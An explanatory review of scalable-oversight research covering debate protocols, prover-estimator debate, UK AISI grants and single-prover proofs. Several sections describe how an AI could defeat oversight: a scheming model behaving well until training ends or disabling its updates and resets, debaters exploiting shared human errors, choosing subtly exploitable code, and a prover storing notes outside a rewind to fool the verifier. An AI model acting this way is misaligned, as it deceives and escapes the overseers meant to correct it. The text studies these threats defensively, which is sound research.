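Two shorter posts took up problems the sketch left open. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) dealt with mistakes people make consistently. If most people misunderstand some point of statistics, adding more judges won't help, and a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards that point.

Irving's remedy lets one debater overrule the judge on a limited share of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may name a class of questions on which he thinks people are unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. The class can't cover more than a fixed share of all questions, say 1%. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any 1% of the judge's answers.

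If Alice claims that a new training method makes models safer, and her only evidence is a correlation that a judge found convincing, Bob can win by overruling that judgment. If she also has a controlled experiment and an independent theoretical reason, he may not be able to overrule enough judgments to defeat her. Nobody has to know beforehand which judgments are wrong.

The remedy assumes that people are wrong on no more than 1% of questions, but the percentage depends on which questions are counted. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter but wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters put to them. It is also unclear how well the rule would work for debaters with limited computing power, because Bob has to decide in advance which of a vast number of questions he would reject.

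In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Failing that, developers could raise the limit until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it would base the limit on usefulness rather than safety.

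Wei Dai also pointed out that the truth about a narrow question may depend on a few facts that make up a tiny share of all questions. Bob could then overrule every relevant judgment, and Alice would lose even though she was right. The rule reduces the risk of accepting false answers, but it also rejects some true ones.

### Choosing among correct answers

Debate about whether an answer is correct gives no protection when there are many correct answers and some are dangerous. An agent asked to write a program might have thousands of working versions to choose from and pick one that will be easy to break into later. A debate about whether the program works would find nothing wrong. Similarly, an agent giving research advice could keep recommending reasonable-looking projects that all serve an aim of its own.

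In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) proposed training the model in a zero-sum game designed so that the best strategy leaves no hidden pattern in these choices. According to UK AISI's agenda, the model's choices should be random with respect to any harmful aim it could foresee. In the programming example, the model would then be no more likely than chance to pick a version with a convenient weakness.

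Like the debate sketch, this assumes that training reaches the game's equilibrium. It also leaves out harmful aims that the model can't foresee. In its agenda, the team listed testing the idea as future work, beginning with tasks in which researchers would plant a hidden aim.

### A model that schemes

The team argues that developers using debate don't need to find out whether a model is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims and behaves well to avoid correction. If developers can trust the rewards and show that the model isn't passing up large ones, its behaviour in training must be close to what the rewards encourage, whatever its motives. An obvious objection is that a scheming model could play honestly until its training ended. In the sketch, training never ends, so there is no later point at which the model can safely change its behaviour. The final claim also already treats every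 remaining error as deliberate sabotage.

This usefully turns a vague question about motives into a more precise one about rewards. But most of the difficulty remains, because nobody knew how to show that a capable model wasn't holding back. A strong enough guarantee would have to cover strategies the developers had never thought of. Continued training also can't correct an action that stops the training. Buhl and colleagues mentioned that the agent might disable its updates or interfere with the reset, and a developer would need separate safeguards against both. They concluded that the argument as a whole was not strong with current techniques.

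### Debate and the team in 2026

The people behind the agenda have kept working on debate, but they have become more openly doubtful about using it to automate alignment research. Buhl, Pfau and Irving co-wrote both the 2025 sketch and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), with different co-authors. In the 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none were scheming. The agents would make the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents built from the same model would tend to make the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols, including debate, may not work for this research because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. The five debates over one paper raise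 the same difficulty.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours, so experiments on these models don't yet show how superhuman debaters would behave.

In its 2025 agenda, the team listed debates with human participants among the experiments it wanted to see. Irving wrote in an online comment that he hoped for more of them, and that later oversight experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. When he described the problem in the 2026 interview, his evidence from human participants was still Beth Barnes's work at OpenAI from 2020 and earlier.

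UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which describes its priorities in 2025, includes plans to improve and test debate. Irving has since moved back to the United States for family reasons and now only advises the institute. On 10 June 2026, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a new nonprofit in *Sequent*, since renamed Resolution. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came with Irving from the alignment team, and others joined from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution lists debate as one of several approaches it may pursue and plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

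In the interview, Irving called UK AISI the largest source of government research capacity on AI safety, and he advised similar institutes in other countries to do some of their own research without trying to evaluate every risk. Resolution will start with a single private funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant includes $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

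## Prover-estimator debate and the theory behind it

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched depends on the mathematical claim that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one without needing vastly more computing power. The claim belongs to complexity theory, where researchers have studied since the 1980s how a weak party can check the work of a strong one.

### How a weak judge can check a strong debater

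Complexity theorists call the strong party the prover and the weak one the verifier. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 isn't prime. Finding its factors takes some searching, but once the prover has named 83 and 97, the verifier only has to multiply them. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in this way in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

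Many claims have no short proof of this kind. If a prover claims that White can force a win from some position in a board game, a list of White's winning moves against every possible reply could be too long to read. But if a second prover disagrees, the two can play the game out, and a verifier who knows the rules can see who won.

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2018. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program *H* that answers yes or no. If Alice makes one statement *x* about a question *q*, the debate settles whether there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes, and such questions make up NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, the debate settles whether there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes for every *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns, debate with optimal play decides every problem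 in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. She must then say how many lie below 500 and how many above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test herself. Counting the primes among all numbers with up to 100 binary digits takes about 100 rounds of debate, although nobody could check those numbers one by one.

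To know which half is wrong, Bob needs the exact count, and for numbers of up to 100 binary digits the best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes about a quadrillion steps. "Optimal play" in the theorem means that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

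### Human judgment as a black box

The theorem also treats the judge as a program, but a real judge is a person. Theorists model a human judge as an oracle, a black box that a computation can question without seeing how the oracle reaches its answers. A proof method relativizes if its guarantee holds for any oracle. UK AISI's alignment team devoted a post in its debate sequence to the need for this property. Nobody can write down the rule people use to decide that a sentence is ambiguous or an experiment is unfair, so a proof that needs the rule doesn't apply to systems trained on human judgment.

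This requirement excludes some famous results. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover, without a second debater, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. His proof requires the verifier to have an exact definition of the problem. She turns it into algebraic equations that would expose a lie about any part of the problem at almost any point she might check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box.

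For example, suppose Alice has drafted a contract of a million sentences and claims that a lawyer would find none of them ambiguous. The judge has time to ask the lawyer about ten. If only one sentence is ambiguous, the judge will almost certainly miss it. Questioning Alice won't help much, because the lawyer's opinion of one sentence need not follow from his opinion of the others, so there are no equations that would expose the lie. But if Bob has found the ambiguous sentence, he can point it out, and the judge can check it by asking the lawyer one question. The argument holds for any lawyer, so it relativizes.

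### Limiting the honest debater's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, wanted a guarantee that held for any oracle and did not require the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. They called the result doubly-efficient debate because both the judge and the honest debater can work efficiently.

Take any yes-or-no problem that a program can decide in *T* steps by putting questions of length *l* to the oracle. Their theorem for debate with cross-examination gives a protocol with these costs:

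- each honest debater takes *O*(*T* log *T*) steps;
- the judge takes *O*(*l* log *T*) steps;
- the judge puts *O*(1) questions to the oracle.

*O*(…) means "at most some constant multiple of", so *O*(1) questions means at most a fixed number, however large *T* is. If *T* rises from a million to a billion, the honest debaters' work grows about 1,500-fold, but the limit on human judgments stays the same. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

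In this protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. She never reads the rest, because she can ask fresh copies of the debaters for the parts she needs. The debaters predict from their training what people would say at each step, so only the judge's own questions require human time.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved a second version for an oracle whose answers vary at random. In their example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people about the flaw. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

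In this version the judge needs *O*(*K*²) questions, where *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. Small shifts at every step can add up, so *K* can grow in proportion to *T*, and the judge would then need more questions than the computation has steps. The method reduces the judge's work only when the conclusion isn't too sensitive to individual answers.

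Alice must also write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. If she has written a large change to a program, she must document how and why every piece works. Bob can then go through all the steps in about the time she took to write them. The theorem does not cover correct answers that lack such an argument of manageable length.

### A flaw that neither debater can locate

The 2018 game avoids all this writing by letting the debaters narrow their dispute. Bob says that a function in Alice's program returns the wrong value, Alice traces the steps, and Bob disputes one call to a library. In the end, a person only has to check which version of the library is installed. Theorists call this recursion because each step repeats the same move on a smaller claim.

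Recursive debate reintroduces the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of computing power. One debater, Alice, splits a false claim into subclaims, at least one of which must be false. Both debaters can quickly establish that the original claim is false, but neither can efficiently find a false subclaim.

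Suppose *x* is RSA-2048, the number from Barnes and Christiano's example, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, because *x* has two prime factors and the smaller one lies in one of the ranges. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking the one with the factor, and Alice then splits whichever range he picks into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that his range still contains the factor is one in a million.

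Alice needs almost no computation to make her argument, while Bob would have to factor *x* to refute it. If a company used such debates for training, it would nearly always reward the liar.

### The protocol step by step

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but Bob no longer chooses the branch. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, released the first version in June 2025. That version's main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, the condition on Alice's arguments. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error. They are co-authors of the July 2026 revision, which gives Irving's affiliation as Resolution. A Coefficient Giving grant supported Li, and a US National Science Foundation institute supported Xun.

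In the revised protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They begin as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.

They then repeat these steps:

3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
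4. She splits the claim into a few subclaims. A fixed rule determines how their answers settle the claim.
5. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together, such as "exactly one of these is false".
6. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives an answer to each subclaim, and the rule combines them into an answer to the current claim. If Alice said "too low", she earns that answer (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
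7. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last split, Alice again says which way Bob's probability is off, and a person's judgment of the remaining claim replaces the random draw. Alice must supply the evidence for that claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards also grow by a factor *ρ* with each round. If there are *d* splits, the weights rise from 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for the first reward to 1 for the final human judgment. A debater who lies early will therefore lose more when the lie comes out than he gained from it.

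### A worked example

Suppose Alice claims that her program works and offers three tests as evidence, any two of which would be enough. With one split and a *ρ* of 1.5, the weights are 0.44, 0.67 and 1.

Bob gives the claim a probability of 100% if he is honest, the program works, and all three tests are sound. The draw then matches Alice's answer, and she earns 0.44. Bob's later estimates are also right, so she earns nothing more.

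Suppose Bob lies and gives the claim only 10%. Alice's first reward falls to 0.04 on average, and she says that his estimate is too low. Bob can then answer truthfully about the tests, giving each one 100%. The result of the draw is then that the program works, and Alice earns 0.67 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.60. He can instead try to stay consistent with his 10% by saying that there is a 90% chance that two of the three tests are bad, without saying which two. Each test then has a 40% chance of being sound, and Alice earns nothing from the draw on average. But she can say "too low" about any test, and when a person judges that test sound, she earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.60. Alice's total is 0.64 in both cases, so Bob would have done better to tell the truth.

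Next, suppose the program doesn't work, and Alice offers an argument with ten steps that must all hold. One step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. Bob has seen the program crash, so he gives the main claim 0%, and Alice's first reward is zero. For the ten steps, he says exactly one is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step is then 90% likely to be right, but all ten are never right together. This agrees with the 0% he gave the main claim, and Alice earns nothing from the draw.

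She now has to pick a step. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so Bob has kept her from gaining on average without finding the bad step.

The protocol has a weakness when the program does work and all ten steps are right. Bob can still give the same dishonest estimates. Alice picks a step, says "too low" and earns only 0.1, when she would have earned 0.44 if Bob had been honest. Bob does better by lying in this case, and Alice's correct argument fails.

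### Stability and the theorem

The three tests and the ten steps differ in stability. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, the combined answer has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong.

With the three tests, two answers must be wrong before the conclusion changes. The average number of wrong answers is at most 3*ε*, so the conclusion is wrong with probability at most 1.5*ε*, and *ρ* is 1.5. With the ten steps, one wrong answer is enough to change the conclusion, so *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If 40 of 60 studies support the drug, ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be overturned before it lost its majority, so *ρ* is 4.

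Setting *ρ* to 10 would make the ten-step argument work, because the early rewards would be too small for Bob to gain by lying. But Alice would then earn only 1/*ρ*², or 0.01, for being honest. Her reward shrinks much further over several rounds. With six splits, she earns 1/128 if *ρ* is 2 and one ten-millionth if *ρ* is 10. A training signal that weak is useless, no better than having Bob pick branches at random in the old protocol.

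The theorem has two parts. Completeness concerns an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are *ρ*-stable, she earns on average at least

1/*ρ*^(*d*+1),

whatever Bob does. Soundness concerns any Alice at all. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average payoff to at most

(the probability that her answer is right)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

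where *η* can be as small as one likes, at a cost in Bob's computing. An Alice who is always wrong therefore earns at most *η*. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument leads the protocol to reject some true answers but not to reward false ones.

Together, the two parts imply that Alice nearly always answers correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she settles on a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Developers could also check whether training had worked, because Alice's average payoff would fall below a known threshold if it hadn't. But the guarantee is about averages, so the judge still can't be sure who is right in any particular debate.

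### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

Alice earns a consistency reward only when she can predict which way Bob's estimate is off. Bob therefore needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth by any method available to her. Similarly, a weather forecaster may not know whether it will rain tomorrow, but her forecasts are good enough if nobody can make money by betting against them.

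To show that such probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever they find a method Alice could use to tell his probabilities from the right answers, they adjust the probabilities to remove her advantage. A standard result limits the number of adjustments needed. Each adjustment uses a method Alice already has, so Bob's work is a limited multiple of hers.

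Nobody could carry out this procedure, because finding each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training has to produce one.

Bob may also need a very large amount of computation. It grows in proportion to *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/*η*², where *q* is the number of subclaims per split and *n* is the length of the question. With three subclaims per split, six splits, *ρ* of 1.5 and an *η* small enough to keep Alice's error rate below 5%, the formula gives about 160 billion times *n*, not counting a constant factor. A debate of that shape has only 729 possible endpoints, so a person could check them all with far less work. The formula is an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need much less. UK AISI lists improving the limit, or proving that it can't be improved, among its open problems. The important theoretical point is that the computation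 Bob needs doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find.

### What remains assumed

The most basic open question is how many real arguments are stable. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) said they could prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge at the end. The method goes back to John von Neumann and works by majority vote, like the three tests. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and a judge may not notice that three studies all rely on the same faulty survey and so count as one.

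Beth Barnes commented that she was really impressed by the technical work, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. She said the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can stay safe by rejecting both. She thought the protocol did not solve the original examples. Irving agreed with her main point.

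Barnes also noted that the 2025 definition of stability seemed to exclude any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that depends on every step. The 2026 definition includes these arguments at a higher *ρ*, but the reward for honesty then shrinks, as in the ten-step example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a language a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

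It is unclear where research advice would fall. Jacob Pfau, then at UK AISI, proposed testing debates on whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the judge can't see the proof. The debaters would have to argue about which proof was more natural, and he couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. A model might know something without being able to support it this way. Barnes mentioned translation learned without any translated examples, where a model may be right about a sentence but have no argument a person could follow. UK AISI adds that Alice needs accurate probability estimates of her own to know which subclaim to pursue.

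Bob needs access to whatever Alice knows. One commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if he can also see her reasoning or her inputs. He said the guarantee would not hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model. *How to Avoid Debate* cites the assumption that the two models are equally able as a reason to look for proofs with a single prover.

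Training is also a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this at Harvard with questions about stories from QuALITY. They began with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in each role and used larger models in place of the human judge. After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover had hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with its main claim, and the estimator assigned each a probability of about 50%, although it had access to the story.

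Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, rather than to scale alone. Their evidence for this is thin. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they never tested an obfuscated argument. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers, whereas the protocol rewards it for keeping the prover's payoff down. The experiment shows that these models could not learn to play the game competently. It remains unknown whether competent players would reach the honest equilibrium.

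Even with perfect training, the method would still depend on the quality of the human answers. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who find every gloomy claim improbable and every cheerful one probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this. Bob would lose if he disagreed with the judges, but also if he agreed, because their answers would contradict one another. He couldn't point out the problem, since he only gives numbers. UK AISI lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination among its open problems.

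Irving replied to Steiner that consistent human errors can spoil the result even when people judge every branch of the argument, which is the full process that debate approximates. He called this "a big issue" and was particularly concerned about companies that plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, because people like to believe a new safety method will work.

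## Government grants and the university proofs that followed

UK AISI opened its grants programme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, and researchers had six weeks to apply. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects. By then, new backers had raised the total funding to £27 million.

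The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, average about £450,000, and can include computing and advice from the institute's alignment team. The Project's £27 million is about three times what Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, though some of the Project's grants last two years. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, estimated that 2024 spending at around $12 million in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

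OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant pays for more of the projects reviewers had already vetted and does not influence the selection. Applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced the grant, so applicants could hardly have tailored their proposals to please it, though they could have done so for Anthropic, which had been a backer from the start.

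*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* notes that many of the alignment questions in the call for proposals concerned scalable oversight and debate. The winning projects cover a much wider range of topics. Scientist AI, from the nonprofit LawZero, is the closest to scalable oversight of the three projects the institute described in its announcement. One part of the system proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also an expert adviser to the Project.

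The other two projects apply the economics of incentives to AI and try to make the results of training more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects: a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system and a study of the data needed to capture people's preferences. A grant pays for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen to study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

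UK AISI said in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer, and still gave that date in *Our priority research areas* in March. By mid-August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

The institute had hoped to attract specialists from outside AI safety, and several cryptographers have since taken its funding and published work on oversight that draws on its ideas. Two of their papers quote the alignment team's view that a proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it holds whatever oracle the computation can query.

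### Why one prover is not always enough

Debate relies on one of the two models arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, released in July 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT find this assumption particularly concerning, because a company that can't trust one model has little reason to trust another. They looked for proofs that need only one prover, like Shamir's, but also work when the answer depends on an oracle such as human judgment.

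An earlier theorem limits what this work can achieve. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. They posted the first version in 2024, before the Alignment Project existed. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle answers each new question at random and repeats that answer if asked again, so one answer gives no information about any other.

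The verifier is then in the same position as the judge of the million-sentence contract with one ambiguous sentence. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if that sentence were clear, so clever questioning won't expose the dishonesty. The judge notices it only if she happens to ask the oracle about that sentence.

The theorem holds even if the prover has limited computing power and the verifier can question it over many rounds. But it excludes only a method that works for all computations and all oracles. Chen, Kalai and Xi found two restricted cases in which a single prover is enough.

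### Checking a random sample

The first case is robust computation. A computation is *ε*-robust if its output stays the same whenever somebody changes at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers. For example, if 800 out of 1,000 people say that a sentence is clear, the majority verdict survives any 299 changes. The basic idea of the protocol is as follows:

1. The prover commits itself to a list of all the questions in the computation and the oracle's answers to them.
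2. It proves that these answers lead to the output it claims. This step doesn't consult the oracle, so the older proof methods work.
3. The verifier picks a few questions at random and puts them to the oracle herself.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction *ε* of the listed answers must be wrong, because fewer wrong answers could not have changed the output. Each random check therefore has a probability greater than *ε* of finding one. The probability that *k* independent checks all miss is less than

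(1 − *ε*)^*k*.

If an output can be false only if at least 30% of the answers are wrong, the probability that 80 checks find no wrong answers is at most 0.7^80, or about 4 in 10^13. This bound is the same for a computation with a thousand answers as for one with a billion.

The method requires many checks when a few wrong answers can change the result. To have a 99% chance of catching a false output, the verifier needs 13 checks if 30% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, 459 if 1% must be wrong, and about 4.6 million if one in a million is enough. If the computation uses only a million answers, checking every answer would take fewer checks.

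In real investigations, later questions often depend on earlier answers. A reviewer who hears that a study was small may next ask how large the effect was. The verifier must therefore also check that the prover asked the right follow-up questions, and this part of the computation may not be robust even if the whole is. A dishonest prover could prepare several slightly different lists and choose among them after seeing what the verifier asked. Chen, Kalai and Xi prevent this by making the prover send a checksum, a short summary computed from the whole list, before the checking begins.

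Their protocol reduces the number of questions put to the oracle, but the verifier's own computing time still grows with the size of the computation. A second version uses cryptography to avoid this growth, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only provers with limited computing power.

### Oracles that follow a formula

In the second case, the oracle's answers all fall on the graph of a low-degree polynomial, such as a straight line or a simple curve. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so to stay on a line, an oracle that lies about one point must also lie about nearly all the others.

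Suppose a database has two entries, 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1. The line through them is 3 + 2*t*. A prover that claims the second entry is 6 must use the line 3 + 3*t*. The verifier checks one of a million positions at random. At *t* = 1,000, for example, the true value is 2,003 and the false one is 3,003. The two lines agree only at *t* = 0, so the verifier has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the false claim.

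*How to Avoid Debate* uses a version of this method with more variables that needs only one question to the oracle. Any database can be extended to a polynomial this way, but values at the new positions generally depend on every entry. Someone the verifier trusts would have to compute them, which would be a lot of work if the database were the web. Human judgment follows no known formula of this kind. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could imitate.

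### Is human judgment robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to assume that computations using human judgment are robust. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a handful of their answers isn't very meaningful. To make a computation more robust, they suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works for some conclusions, such as whether most readers find a text clear, but not for many of the conclusions that matter in oversight. The paper's opening example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one clause in 1,000 is bad, the contract is bad, and the prover has to lie about only that clause. Eighty random checks will miss it 92% of the time. The same checks would almost certainly expose a contract in which 30% of the clauses were bad, but reading a few pages would too.

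Asking several people about each clause doesn't solve the problem. With three people per clause there are 3,000 answers, and changing two of them reverses the majority on the bad clause. Two in 3,000 is a smaller share than one in 1,000, so the computation is less robust, even though each majority answer is more reliable. The extra answers would help if they were mostly about the bad clause, but a verifier who knew which clause that was could read it directly.

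A conclusion is robust when many separate pieces of evidence support it and no small group of them is essential. Prover-estimator debate works best on much the same kind of conclusion, so removing the second debater still leaves open how many real research findings have this kind of support.

Safety research in particular gives some reason for doubt. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers an experiment on a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Someone has to judge how relevant the experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, and misjudging this could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. Experts may also disagree about the experiment's relevance, in which case the oracle's answer depends on whom the verifier asks. The paper leaves open how extensive this problem is in alignment research.

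The prover also has to know what the oracle would say. In the theorems, the prover can ask the oracle as many questions as the computation requires. If the oracle is a person, this would use up the human time that the method is supposed to save, so a model would have to predict the answers. If 2% of its predictions were wrong, a prover with a correct conclusion would pass 80 checks in a row only about one time in five, and the verifier would reject it the rest of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to be equally certain.

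Spot checks also can't correct errors that people share, because the prover's list and the verifier's sample will contain the same ones.

### Rewinding the prover

Debate still required less work from the verifier than the single-prover protocols did. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap by using the verifier's ability to control the machine an AI model runs on. She can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first. With a chatbot, this can be as simple as resubmitting the conversation up to an earlier point.

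Ziyi Guan, Kalai and Xi are at MIT. Ron Rothblum is at the Technion in Israel and at Succinct, a company that builds proof software. The paper acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and the US National Science Foundation. Rothblum also had support from ARIA, a British research agency and one of the Project's backers.

Rewinding solves a practical problem with the spot check. The prover's list may contain millions of answers, too many to send. If the prover keeps the list and the verifier asks for single entries, a dishonest prover can make up each entry to fit its earlier answers. For example, if it has told the verifier that a sensor was switched off at noon, it can say that there is no reading when she asks for the noon temperature. After a rewind, it has no record of the sensor question, so its answer about the temperature has to fit whatever else she might have asked. It can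 do no better than a prover that fixed the whole list in advance.

Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding one prover is as powerful as questioning several provers who can't communicate, apart from some difference in error rates. Police get a similar benefit from interviewing two suspects in separate rooms. Like rewinding, cross-examination in debate relies on saved copies of the model.

The verifier must also check that the listed answers lead to the claimed output, without repeating the calculation. The prover therefore encodes the answers and its working with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that she can test the whole by reading small parts of it. The guarantees for an *ε*-robust computation with *n* bits of input, *m* bits of output and *S* basic steps are, leaving out logarithmic factors:

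- the verifier's time grows in proportion to *n* + *m* + 1/*ε*;
- she asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/*ε*;
- the honest prover's time grows in proportion to *n* + *m* + *S*, plus a term for 1/*ε*, so it takes not much longer than the computation itself;
- a dishonest prover succeeds at most one time in three.

After 26 runs, each starting from the same saved state, the chance of accepting a false output falls below one in a trillion. The verifier also has to read the description of the computation once beforehand. This takes about as long as running the computation, so the method saves time only if she uses the same computation on many inputs.

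All this holds without cryptography, however much computing power the prover has. One reason Guan and colleagues give for avoiding cryptography is that AI systems have recently produced results, still under review, that would lead to faster attacks on a widely used kind of encryption. In a separate test on an ordinary computation without an oracle, their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as a leading cryptographic system.

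The guarantee fails if a dishonest prover can store information somewhere that the rewind doesn't reach. A model that can write to an outside file could note down each question and read its notes after the rewind. Developers would have to isolate the model well enough to rule this out.

### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on the digit task from the 2018 debate paper. Their oracle was a classifier with the same design as the original judge. The computation queried the classifier many times on whether the digit in one image was, say, a 5, each time using a random set of six pixels from that image. The computation's output was yes if more than half the answers were yes.

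They ran this on up to 50 images, with between 256 and about 67 million (2^26) sets of pixels for each. Changing the result typically required changing 30% to 32% of the answers. The table gives the medians at five sizes.

| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asked | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 |
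| 1,048,576 | 76 | 238 microseconds | 3.97 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.17 |
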